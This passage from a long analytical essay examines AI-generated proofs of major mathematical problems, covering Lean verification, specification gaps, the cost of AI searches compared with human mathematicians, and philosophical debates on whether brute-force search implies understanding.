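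The usual protection is to export the proof as plain data and run it through other checkers. Andrew Sutherland of MIT did so on the day of the release. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one independent checker, nanoda, accepted the full proof in less than 28 minutes. Different people wrote these checkers in different programming languages, so they are much less likely to miss the same error than 64 checks by a single language model. Two of them, including Breitner's con-leche, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

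The specification gap remains, and no checker can close it. Buzzard gives a short example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If someone writes this in Lean for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, the statement is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement still looks right and compiles.

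This mistake is harmless because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes the statement true but too easy is more dangerous. Suppose the file correctly required positive numbers but also required a and b to be equal. The equation would then be 2aⁿ = cⁿ, making c/a an nth root of 2. No such root is a fraction, so a few lines would prove the statement, and Lean would accept them. Google DeepMind's Aletheia made a similar mistake in prose when it correctly answered 50 questions Erdős had not meant to ask.

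How hard the gap is to close depends on the definitions a statement needs. The AI company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. To be sure of the statement, someone would have to read roughly 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard knows of nobody who has checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, which would have been false if a definition had accidentally left a group off the list. But a proof cannot rule out a definition that is too broad.

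Buzzard also found that, for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's October release, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. The code for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, for example, proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise. This leaves about 250 main results with a Lean statement, fewer than the 300 in the October count, though the two counts may group results differently.

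The Riemann hypothesis is an easy case by comparison. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the archive, shows that two short files contain everything Alpöge claims to have proved. A reader can ignore the other 175,185 files, because a mistake there would have stopped the proof from compiling. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* how they added the statement to Mathlib. It was written before there was a proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit one. They used the same theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, and that proof would probably have failed if the basic definitions had been wrong.

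### Certainty about Fermat's Last Theorem

The Riemann hypothesis has a computer-checked proof but no explanation yet. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the explanation came first. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and number theorists have studied, simplified and taught it ever since. The first complete Lean proof came in September 2026, when dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, following an exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor.

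Anthropic reports that the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had done and stopped cooperating effectively. The agents succeeded with Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of all the theorems still to prove and a plain-language description of each. Humans guided them only with occasional remarks about which part to do next. The finished proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. A comparison program confirmed that the final theorem matches Mathlib's statement, which avoids the mistake with zero.

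Buzzard had a five-year grant of £1 million to formalise the same theorem. He checked the code for signs of cheating and found none, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. But he wrote that the proof "just faithfully follows the early literature" and "adds nothing" to the mathematics. He was already 99.9% sure that Wiles's proof was correct, so the Lean version could remove little doubt. He was much more impressed that models might now formalise new research as it appears and find errors in the existing literature.

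His grant also committed him to build a document that lets people explore the modern proof. He doubts that Anthropic will write one. A reader of a Lean file can see that a step follows from earlier steps, but not why anyone would take it or which of the 29,500 theorems contain the main ideas. Buzzard could say that the formalisation taught mathematicians nothing because Wiles and others had already explained the proof. But the Riemann archive contains ideas that no one has explained yet. Pagel expects it to include new links between branches of mathematics, but "no one knows where or what".

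The Fermat project also allows a rough estimate of the computing behind the Riemann archive, which Alpöge has not disclosed. The agents on Fermat produced about six billion output tokens, or 460 for each line of Lean. The Next Web puts the cost at $300,000 at public prices. At the same rate, 17.4 million lines would take about eight billion tokens, or $400,000. This covers only the formalisation, and the search for the argument may have cost far more. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) guesses that the whole project used at least 1,000 times the computation of the blogger's own recent result, on which he spent $1,300. That guess would suggest a total of at least $1.3 million.

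Anthropic says Claude has often formalised new results while still developing the proof, and that it appears to use the partial Lean files to test its hypotheses. If it worked this way on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude would have used Lean in the search as well as for the final check.

### Five pages on invariant subspaces

A rotation of ordinary space moves almost every point but leaves its axis in place. In any finite number of dimensions, every linear transformation maps some line into itself if you allow complex numbers. Mathematicians use these lines, and larger subspaces with the same property, to break the transformation into simpler parts. The invariant subspace problem is whether similar subspaces always exist in infinitely many dimensions.

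The setting is a Hilbert space, which has distances and angles like ordinary space. The standard example, ℓ², consists of all infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. An operator T is a linear transformation of this space, and it is bounded if there is a single limit to how much it stretches any list. A subspace is closed if it contains every point that its own points approach. The question is whether every bounded operator maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself.

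One can try to build such a subspace by starting with any nonzero vector x and taking all finite linear combinations of x, Tx, T²x and so on. T maps each of these combinations to another of the same form. Including their limits gives a closed invariant subspace, but it may be the whole space. A counterexample is therefore an operator for which these combinations come arbitrarily close to every vector, whichever nonzero x you start with.

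*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) summarises the history of the invariant subspace problem. In 1954 Aronszajn and Smith proved that invariant subspaces exist for compact operators, which resemble finite-dimensional ones. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read found counterexamples in Banach spaces, which have distances but not necessarily angles. The problem remained open for Hilbert spaces. Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced in 2013 that every operator on them has an invariant subspace, but withdrew the proof after a gap appeared within days. Enflo announced the same answer in 2023, but mathematicians never validated his proof.

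In contrast, Anthropic's researchers read Claude's argument and confirmed it after an internal research model found the counterexample on 14 November. They also worked with Claude on the presentation.

The construction starts with nilpotent operators, which turn every vector into zero if you apply them enough times. For example, the operator that changes (a, b, c) to (0, a, b) gives zero after three applications. Claude uses such operators as blocks to build a sequence of operators in larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces, and the counterexample is the limit of the sequence. The proof assumes that the limit has an invariant subspace and derives a contradiction.

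Part of the method came from OpenAI, whose model had constructed an operator T with no hyperinvariant subspace in October. A hyperinvariant subspace of T is one that every operator commuting with T maps into itself. This is a weaker result, since an operator without hyperinvariant subspaces may still have invariant ones. Claude read the construction on 5 November while working on its own proof.

OpenAI's construction separates the blocks with projections that commute with the operator T. This approach could not settle the full problem, because the range of such a projection P is an invariant subspace. For any vector x, T(Px) = P(Tx), so T maps the range into itself. Claude instead linked copies of the same block by small disturbances. This change is easy to describe once someone has found it, as was the change from single terms to eigenvalues in the August result.

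The Lean version has only 3,753 lines. In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself describes rebuilding the code and checking it with three kernels. To test for a specification gap, the auditors unfolded every definition and confirmed that the theorem concerns Hilbert spaces and not merely Banach spaces. They also deleted "closed" from the statement, which makes it false because the finite combinations of x, Tx, T²x and so on never fill the whole space by themselves. As expected, the proof then failed to compile.

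Anthropic notes that no machine has checked whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper, and it lists the differences between the two versions. In the paper, the approximating operators approach the limit uniformly, for all vectors of length one at once, while in Lean they approach it for each vector separately. One estimate near the end has an extra factor of two in Lean. These differences don't affect the theorem.

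The early reception was cautious but favourable. Matemáticas y sus fronteras recalled the 2013 gap and warned that in mathematics an announcement is only the beginning. The mathematician Cătălin Badea published a self-contained explanation of the construction within four days of the release. As of 6 December, the auditors knew of no correction, and journal review was still pending.

### Whether a long proof lacks insight

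Alpöge expected people to simplify the Riemann proof massively, perhaps immediately. Volunteers began by deleting code that the final theorems did not use. According to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), this would have removed at most about 8% of the archive, and the trimmed version never compiled. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, several colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a complete rewrite in about 76,000 lines of code, or 113,000 with comments and blank lines. By total line count, it is about 150 times shorter than the original, and an ordinary computer can build it in an hour or two.

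Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo confirmed that the rewrite proves the same five theorems. The proof became 150 times shorter within five days, though the original search had not changed, so the 17 million lines were a poor measure of how little Claude understood.

Much of the original length came from building mathematics that Mathlib lacked. Only 6.6% of the archive belongs to the final argument, and the rest builds tools for it, including many established theories that a paper would cite. The Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem is long for the same reason, with about 100,000 lines for each of the 129 pages in Wiles's proof. The proof of the four-colour theorem, by contrast, is long because it works through many separate cases.

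Estimates in pages are no more reliable. Jay equates 14.7 million lines with 250,000 pages, or 59 lines per page, and concludes that the compact version would fill fewer than 1,300 pages. Each page of the invariant subspace paper corresponds to about 750 lines of Lean, and at that density the compact proof would fit into about 100 pages. The two estimates differ by a factor of 13 only because the invariant subspace paper leaves more steps to the reader.

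A hundred pages is probably too few. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page guide to the proof for the zeta function, written with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. It comes closest so far to a readable account, but it reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses and does not fully prove any of them. A human proof could also be long. Mowshowitz mentions that the mathematician Alessandro Masullo has a 940-page manuscript on a different approach, which Masullo says is far from ready.

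The shortest version isn't the easiest to understand either. Sernau's team released a second edition with a clearer structure and many explanations, and at about 300,000 lines of code it is four times as long as the compact one. Lei and Ren's readable account of the forced Navier–Stokes proof is also longer than the original. Someone who wants to learn from a proof needs the main ideas, their motivation and some sign of which parts are routine, which all take space.

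The complaint about length still has some merit. A mathematician who fully understood an argument would not normally write it 150 times longer than necessary, so the first archive suggests that neither Claude nor Alpöge had a clear overall view of the proof when they released it. Alpöge said much the same about himself. But this is a lack of organisation after the discovery, which is compatible with real insight during the search. For example, the suggestion to use √X lifts takes one line, and the 17 million lines around it did not make it less useful.

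A short proof does not show that the search was short, either. Anthropic has not published how many ideas Claude tried before it found the five-page counterexample, and a proof found by luck after thousands of failures could be just as short. To judge whether a search was brute force, we need to know how many attempts it made and how it chose them, neither of which we can infer from the proof's length.

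## What the solutions cost, compared with one another and with human work

The table gives a price per correct result for the main cases, based on what the developers disclosed. For the zeta-function search and the September Navier–Stokes search, the price is the number of output tokens times $50 per million, OpenAI's list price for GPT-6 Astra. A blank cell means the developer did not disclose the information.

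| Case | Output tokens | Estimated price per result | Tools in the search | Failures counted? | Check | Human steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 Olympiad | | | None | No | Former medallists | |
| Nvidia, 2026 Olympiad | 580 million per solved problem | | None | Yes | Official graders | |
| First Proof, June, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | | $23 | | Yes | Referees | None |
| First Proof, October, GPT-6 Astra | | $5 | | Yes | Referees | None |
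| First Proof, October, ProofCouncil | | $210 | | Yes | Referees | None |
| 68 Erdős problems, GPT-6 Astra | | $10,000–44,000 | Code, Lean, stored papers | Yes | Lean | None |
| Unit distances, May | | | | No | Nine mathematicians | |
| Zeros of the zeta function, August | 31 million | $1,550 | Code, literature search | Only within the run | Mathematicians, Lean | Encouragement, a target |
| OpenAI's ten results, August | | $200 | | No | Lean | Staff wrote the papers |
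| Navier–Stokes with a force, September | 130 billion | $6.5 million | Code, stored web pages | No | Lean | Choice of problem, merged prompts |
| OpenAI's 372 results, October | 1–20 million per attempt | $1,100–10,800 | | Yes | Lean for 300 of 722 papers | Mostly one prompt |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | | | Probably Lean | No | Lean | Overall plan |
| Invariant subspaces, December | | | | No | Researchers, Lean | Help with presentation |

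Costs are least well documented for some of the best-known results. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, said after the 2025 contest that the organisation could not validate how much computing the AI companies had used. Adamczewski and Bloom call announcements of successes alone a numerator without a denominator, and quote a 2026 lecture in which Tao complained that "Successes are announced and failures are not."

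Solutions to open problems cost from $200 to $6.5 million, a factor of more than 30,000. In First Proof, the two single models in the table cost only $5 and $23 per correct answer, but experts had already solved those problems.

### Why the prices are hard to compare

Much of the range reflects the difficulty of the problems, but the prices also assume different token rates. OpenAI priced its ten August results at Sol's rates, although an early version of Astra had found them. Adamczewski and Bloom calculate that the same tokens cost 1.8 to 2.0 times as much at Astra's rates, which would make the total $3,600 to $4,000 instead of $2,000. In their own test, the program also charged Astra's work at Sol's rates, because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's. Most failed attempts had therefore used $545 to $572 of computing at Astra's rates by the time they reached the nominal $300 limit. The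 $20,000 they give for the whole run appears to count only the first $300 of each attempt, while the computing used comes to about $37,000.

Astra's price also rises from $50 to $75 per million output tokens when the model processes a very long text. At the higher rate, the Navier–Stokes search would cost $9.8 million, close to the top of NPR's range of $6–10 million.

A token count is a poor guide to cost unless it separates the tokens a model reads from those it writes. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a month in which the engineer Peter Steinberger ran about 100 coding agents. They used 603 billion tokens, twice as many as OpenAI reported for its whole Millennium effort, but the bill was $1.3 million, or about $2.16 per million tokens. Willison (2026) estimated that OpenAI's effort cost $15 million, more than ten times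 as much. Most of Steinberger's tokens were probably text that the agents read, much of it more than once, whereas OpenAI counted only the tokens its agents wrote.

Reading is cheap per token, particularly when the text is cached, meaning the model has already processed it in an earlier request. A million cached tokens cost $1 with Astra. If the Navier–Stokes agents read 50 cached tokens for every token they wrote, reading would double the bill to $13 million. To reach Latent Space's figure of over $40 million, they would have to read about 260 for every token written. That ratio is possible for agents that reread long files at every step, but OpenAI has not published the actual ratio.

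Nvidia disclosed 4,785 hours of processor time but no price. At an assumed rental rate of $5 an hour per processor, that comes to about $24,000, or $6,000 for each of the four solved problems. At Astra's output price, the same number of tokens would cost $116,000. The first total estimates the cost of running an open model, while the second is what a customer would pay to use a different model.

### What headline prices leave out

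Adamczewski and Bloom published enough about Astra's attempts at the 68 Erdős problems to show how much the failures affect the cost. Besides the main test, they made many attempts with larger budgets and different settings. Astra solved five of the problems across all attempts.

| What the price includes | Total | Per problem solved |
|---|---|---|
| The cheapest successful attempt at each of the five problems | $1,586 | $317 |
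| All 14 successful attempts | $4,566 | $913 |
| All attempts | over $220,000 | over $44,000 |

About 98% of the money therefore went to attempts that failed. An announcement of the five solutions alone could truthfully have reported a cost of $317 each, but the cost per success, counting the failures, was 139 times as much. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, for as little as $47, and another in all four. It completed 172 attempts at 56 other problems without solving any. Most of the failures therefore came from problems that Astra could not solve, rather than from bad luck on problems that it could.

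The number of successes can be uncertain too. If each attempt cost $300, Google DeepMind's nine solutions from 353 attempts cost about $11,800 each. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the 353 were formal statements, some of them parts or variants of the same problem, and that the nine solved statements belong to seven problems. They consider only four of the seven unambiguously resolved. Counting only those four raises the cost to about $26,500 per problem.

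Checking proofs can cost far more than searching for them. The referees in First Proof's June round spent roughly 12 hours on each proof. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, refereeing ten answers from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro would cost about $12,000. Generating those answers cost $117. Five were correct, so including the refereeing raises the cost of each correct answer from $23 to about $2,420.

Even a reader who can pay referees may have trouble finding them. Grossman (2026), in *Mathslopapocalypse*, recalls asking a specialist how many people in the world could understand her work and being told "Maybe 20 or 30".

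Lean reduces the checking but adds the work of formalisation. OpenAI has not said how much it cost to have Astra translate the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, which took 17 hours. Cook estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours. At the same hourly rate, that would have cost $13.3 million, twice the estimated cost of the search.

Headline prices also leave out the time people spend choosing problems, writing prompts and turning the output into papers. dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, reports being about 50% more productive with AI, which means a piece of work still takes about two thirds of the original time, even though AI often does in minutes what used to take hours.

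Training is the hardest cost to assign. Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion and that the model writes 10¹⁵ tokens before its developer retires it. Each million tokens then accounts for $1 of the training cost, and the Navier–Stokes search accounts for $130,000. If the developer had used the model only for that search, the search would account for the full $1 billion.

### What a mathematician's work costs

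Assuming a round rate of $100 an hour, including benefits and an office, a senior mathematician at an American university costs $200,000 for a year of 2,000 working hours. Actual costs vary a good deal. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years before announcing a proof. Seven years would cost $1.4 million at this rate, or $0.7 million to $2.8 million if the rate is halved or doubled. Wiles's teaching duties during that time lower the estimate, but he then needed more than a year to repair a gap in the proof with Richard Taylor's help, which raises it.

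The cost estimate for Wiles is about a fifth of the estimate for the Navier–Stokes search, but it covers only the person who succeeded. The cost per success must also include everyone who tried and failed. Universities pay for those attempts through ordinary salaries, so they are never counted as part of a theorem's cost. Mathematicians lose too, because, as Grey Enlightenment notes, nobody gets credit for an unsuccessful approach or recovers the time it took.

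The open-problems part of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* estimates how many mathematicians have seriously tried each problem, from 2–4 people to 50–100. If each person spent a year on a problem, at $200,000 per year, the unsuccessful attempts cost $400,000–$800,000 for a problem tried by 2–4 people and $10–$20 million for one tried by 50–100.

The $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes would pay for about 33 years of a mathematician's work. Wiles spent about seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem, but people tried to prove it for over 350 years. The total time they spent is unknown but surely more than 33 years, since one person working on it for one year in every decade would have been enough to exceed that.

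One can object that failed human attempts aren't wasted. Work on Fermat's Last Theorem contributed to algebraic number theory, which now has many other uses, so it would be unfair to count all of that work toward one proof. Failed AI attempts can also be useful. In the zeta search, one subagent's failure suggested the next one's task. But other people can't build on failures that a company doesn't publish, and Epoch AI says that AI companies have disclosed little about the experiments behind their most impressive results.

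The cost of earlier successful work, by contrast, belongs on both sides of the comparison. Wiles built on decades of other people's theorems, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the web. Neither Wiles nor OpenAI paid the cost of producing that mathematics.

These sums are small compared with what society spends on mathematics. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, estimates that the United States has roughly 8,000 academic research mathematicians. At $200,000 each, they cost $1.6 billion a year. The $15 million cost of OpenAI's effort on all the Millennium problems would pay for 75 of these mathematicians for a year, or all of them for about three and a half days.

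### Education, data and energy

Human proofs also look cheap because their price leaves out the cost of educating mathematicians. *The Mathematicians Are the AI Higher Ed Canary* (Saunders, 2026) cites a US National Science Foundation count of about 2,000 American doctorates a year in mathematics and statistics. If each takes five years at $60,000 a year, again an assumption, each year's doctorates cost $600 million in total.

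A community of 8,000 researchers with 40-year careers needs only 200 new members a year. Dividing the cost of all 2,000 doctorates among those 200 people gives $3 million each, or $75,000 for each year of a career. This deliberately overstates the cost, since the other graduates also do useful work. Even so, it raises the cost of a year of a mathematician's work only from $200,000 to $275,000, and the cost of Wiles's seven years from $1.4 million to $1.9 million. School and undergraduate teaching would add somewhat more. Education is therefore a real omitted cost, but probably a much smaller one than other people's failed attempts.

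The usual reply is that a person learns from far less data than a model and uses far less energy. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. A person who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 330 million words by the age of 30, or about 440 million tokens, so the model received about 34,000 times as much text. This comparison leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain and what people learn from seeing, handling things and being corrected. But those experiences contain hardly any advanced mathematics, so they do little to explain how someone can master a field from a few shelves of books.

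A human body runs on about 100 watts, or 2,000 kilocalories a day. Over 30 years it uses about 26,000 kilowatt-hours. Meta trained the 2024 model for 30.8 million GPU-hours on processors rated at 700 watts. At that rating, the processors used about 21.6 million kilowatt-hours, not counting cooling and other equipment, which is as much energy as about 820 people use by the age of 30.

Nvidia's 2026 Olympiad entry used about 7,200 kilowatt-hours, if each processor drew 1.5 kilowatts including its share of the surrounding equipment. A student's body uses 0.9 kilowatt-hours during the nine-hour contest, about one eight-thousandth as much. But an 18-year-old has used about 15,800 kilowatt-hours since birth, more than twice as much as Nvidia's run. The comparison therefore depends on whether we count preparation, and counting the student's means counting the model's training too.

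The energy argument is weaker than the data argument because one trained model can serve many people at once. If it does the work of more than 820 people, training it takes less energy per worker than raising a human. But sharing a model does not reduce the text it needs before it can do the work. Whether learning from less data also means understanding more is a separate question.

### How fast the price falls

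Dollar comparisons soon go out of date. OpenAI charged a promotional price of $20 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its successor, GPT-6 Sol, costs $10. If the new model needs no more tokens for the same problem, the price of solving it has halved.

Comparing systems on the same problems gives better evidence. ByteDance's two versions of Seed-Prover, both from 2025, attempted the same Putnam problems on the same type of processor. Dividing the computing by the share of problems solved gives about 36 processor-days per solution for the original version and 11 for version 1.5. This roughly threefold drop is in the amount of computing used, so it doesn't reflect lower computing prices. In First Proof, the price per correct answer from OpenAI's model fell from $23 in June to $5 in October, but the questions were different and may not have been equally hard.

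Newer models can solve some harder problems that older models couldn't solve at all, though the solutions are expensive. In Adamczewski and Bloom's main test, GPT-6 Astra was the only model to solve any of the Erdős problems. The older models therefore have no cost per solution, so we can't calculate a percentage fall.

In April 2026, the former research mathematician David Bessis imagined a company spending a few billion dollars on computing to tackle the Riemann hypothesis and producing a two-million-line Lean proof. He recalled this scenario in *Beyond the theorem economy* (Bessis 2026), three days after Alpöge released a proof more than eight times as long. Anthropic has not disclosed what that proof cost, so we don't know how far its cost was from the billions Bessis imagined.

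Step 2 of the sceptical argument, that the text costs far more than a person's insight, is therefore at best true for now. If prices halve every year, then in just over five years a search that costs $6.5 million today will cost less than a year of a mathematician's work. If they fall tenfold every year, this will take about 18 months.

The reason for the fall in price also matters. Cheaper processors would reduce the price of the Navier–Stokes search, but it would still use 130 billion tokens and be no more or less like brute force than before. A model that found the proof with a thousandth of the tokens would have searched differently. Critics who argue from expense should therefore count tokens and attempts, which do not change with the price of electricity or a company's discounts.

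Falling prices need not make the most ambitious searches cheaper, because developers can spend the savings on harder problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) points out that nobody needs to pay for the same proof twice. OpenAI's ten August results took about $2,000 worth of tokens, and a month later the company used about $15 million worth on the Millennium problems.

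## Whether an expensive solution counts as understanding

Step 3 of the sceptical argument is that if a search was expensive, its result shows no understanding. This confuses whether the model understands the mathematics with whether people understand more once they have the proof. Thousands of students can learn from a textbook that understands nothing, and a mathematician who dies without writing anything down may have understood a great deal without teaching anyone.

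### Looking up the answer

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that passes an hour-long Turing test, a typed conversation in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. Its programmers have listed every conversation that can be typed in an hour and in which one side always replies sensibly. After each remark from the judge, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next sentence.

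Block's machine can respond sensibly to anything, but he thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever reply. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. Hanoch Ben-Yami disagrees in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that what counts is the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour, not of its processes.

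If Block is right, we need to look at how a model finds its proofs. It cannot find them by lookup alone. Block assumes 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and 100 sentences in an hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes about as much storage as 700 million pages of plain text. It could store many published proofs, and it resembles Block's machine when it repeats one. But it could not store prepared answers to every question, and nobody could have prepared an answer to a problem that was still open.

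Another of Block's examples is closer to what the critics have in mind. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. His play is brilliant, but it is not evidence of his intelligence because the moves are theirs. ProofCouncil did the same kind of copying in First Proof when it translated a published proof about Möbius bands. The August result on the zeta function is different because its main step had been an open problem, with no known solution to copy.

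### The Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines being locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes. He uses the rules to choose which symbols to hand out in response to the ones people hand in. With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He argues that a computer running a program does nothing more than this, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

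The usual reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man is only part of a system, which also includes the rules and paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. A defender of the reply can insist that a system inside a person's head may understand things the person doesn't. No experiment could settle this, because both sides agree about everything the man would do.

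Searle's Chinese room argument does not support the claim that using a lot of computation counts against understanding. If Searle is right, a program that found the zeta proof in 1,000 tokens would understand as little as one that needed 31 million, so critics who rely on him should not cite the number of tokens as evidence.

### Whether efficiency matters

Many critics of Searle think his story misleads us by making us picture a very simple program, such as Block's list, as Scott Aaronson describes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Block's list would be too large to fit in the observable universe. If a compact, efficient program could hold the same conversation, the critics argue, we could explain this only by supposing that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason.

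The scale of the calculation also makes Searle's room hard to imagine correctly, so our intuitions about it may not be reliable. If we assume that a model performs a trillion arithmetic operations for each token, the zeta search took about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations to produce its output. At one operation a second, the man in the room would need about a trillion years.

Aaronson finds the efficiency argument extremely interesting but is reluctant to endorse it. He claims only that anyone who says no computer could pass a test of limited length must say something about the time or memory required, since a large enough list could pass any such test.

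Block had already considered a definition of intelligence that requires a system to prevent its search from growing exponentially. He replied that people may also fail this test if it means avoiding exponential growth altogether, since we may only postpone it long enough for practical purposes. If postponing it is enough, some version of his machine might pass. He also imagined a computer that imitates a philosopher by calculating the path of every particle in the philosopher's body. The computation grows only in proportion to the length of the conversation, but he doubts that the computer is doing philosophy. So efficiency may be evidence of intelligence without being the same thing.

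Aaronson's paper also illustrates brute force with the problem of putting 21 pigeons into 20 holes so that no two share a hole. A person sees at once that this is impossible because there are more pigeons than holes. Trying every arrangement takes 20²¹ steps, or about 2 × 10²⁷, and adding one pigeon and one hole multiplies the work by more than 50. Standard programs for logical puzzles also take exponentially long on this problem because they don't compare the number of pigeons with the number of holes.

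How fast the computation grows with the number of decisions is a much better sign of blind search than a single large total. The agents on the Navier–Stokes problem wrote about a million times as much text as the final paper contains. A million is roughly 2²⁰, so that is enough text for a complete draft for every combination of only 20 yes-or-no decisions. A 166-page proof surely involves many more decisions than that.

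The agents must therefore have made most of the decisions well or found ways to test them separately. With 1,000 decisions and ten options for each, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, but testing the options one decision at a time takes only 10,000 tests. To do this, a solver has to find out how to divide the problem into parts that can be tested separately, and doing so uses the problem's structure. A search can therefore cost millions of dollars and still use a great deal of structure.

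ByteDance's results on the Putnam problems are better evidence for the critics, because the computation the system needed rose exponentially as it moved on to harder problems. But the effort people need may rise in the same way, since they solve many problems in an afternoon and took more than 350 years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Chollet's definition and the o3 results

François Chollet proposed in 2019 that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what a solver already knows and has practised. His ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from coloured grids, are meant to measure this. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 did far better on them than any previous language model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives o3's results on 100 private puzzles.

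| | 6 attempts per puzzle | 1,024 attempts per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |

Paying a person to solve a puzzle would cost about $5. Chollet speculated that o3 searches through possible chains of thought, each a program written in ordinary language, and that another model probably scores how promising each chain is. Because these programs are only text, the system can't test them by running them, so the scores may be wrong on unfamiliar puzzles.

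Chollet wrote that the scores "aren't just the result of applying brute force compute", and he thought that no amount of computing would have got such results from GPT-4. The table supports him. Attempts average about 56,000 tokens in both columns, and six per puzzle were enough to solve three quarters of the puzzles. Another 1,018 attempts per puzzle cut the failures only by about half, from 24.3% to 12.5%. The price of $4,560 therefore reflects a very inefficient effort to solve the last few puzzles.

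Practice also helped the early version, which OpenAI had trained on most of the public practice puzzles. ARC Prize later tested the public release of o3, which had no such direct training, and it scored 41% at its lowest reasoning setting and 53% at the middle one. OpenAI had changed the model in other ways too, so we can't attribute the whole drop to practice.

Chollet's definition concerns how efficiently a system learns, which has little to do with the price of one proof. By this definition, models learn poorly even if their proofs are cheap, because they need far more text than a person does. Within a single project, however, they can learn quickly. For example, Claude went beyond OpenAI's October work on invariant subspaces within nine days of reading it.

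Many later attempts at the puzzles relied on refinement loops, the main theme of *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A refinement loop uses feedback to repeatedly improve a program for one puzzle, much as Huang and Yang's loop improves a proof. Some of these systems did well with networks of only seven million parameters and no earlier training, so a good loop can partly make up for a lack of stored knowledge.

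### LeCun's objection to searching over tokens

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, objects to the kind of search that Chollet described. "There's no search in a pure LLM," he says in an interview (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, in *Learning Abstractions*). In some newer systems that do search, a language model writes many sequences of tokens and a second network picks the best, but LeCun no longer counts these systems as pure language models. He also calls written chains of thought "a very, very inefficient way" to approach reasoning (Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*).

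LeCun thinks that intelligence depends on finding a representation that leaves out irrelevant details. For example, some planets occasionally appear from Earth to move backwards across the sky, and describing this takes complicated rules. If you picture Earth and the planets all circling the Sun, the backward motion is what you would expect to see when one planet overtakes another. A system that works in such a representation has far fewer possibilities to search.

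The objection is weaker for mathematics than for the physical world, partly for reasons LeCun gives. Predicting every detail is a serious problem with video but less of one with language, which has a finite number of words. A computer can also check a proof, whereas most other answers need a human judge. More importantly, models that write tokens have found useful changes of representation, such as the switch from single terms to eigenvalues in the zeta proof. The model may well have made this change internally before it wrote anything. LeCun could still be right that another design would have found the proof with much less text.

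### Five things that someone who understands can do

We can't observe understanding directly in people either, so we judge it by what they can do. Aaronson suggests that much of what we call knowledge is the ability to answer a large range of questions in a reasonable time. Someone who knows Spanish, for example, can do more than recite a list of sentences. How well you know a fact also depends on the question. You can quickly check that 43 × 37 = 1,591, since it is 40² − 3², but you might take a while to find the factors if you were given only 1,591.

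Someone who understands a piece of mathematics can usually explain it, apply its ideas elsewhere, shorten a proof, judge what matters and notice mistakes. People vary in these abilities, and so do models.

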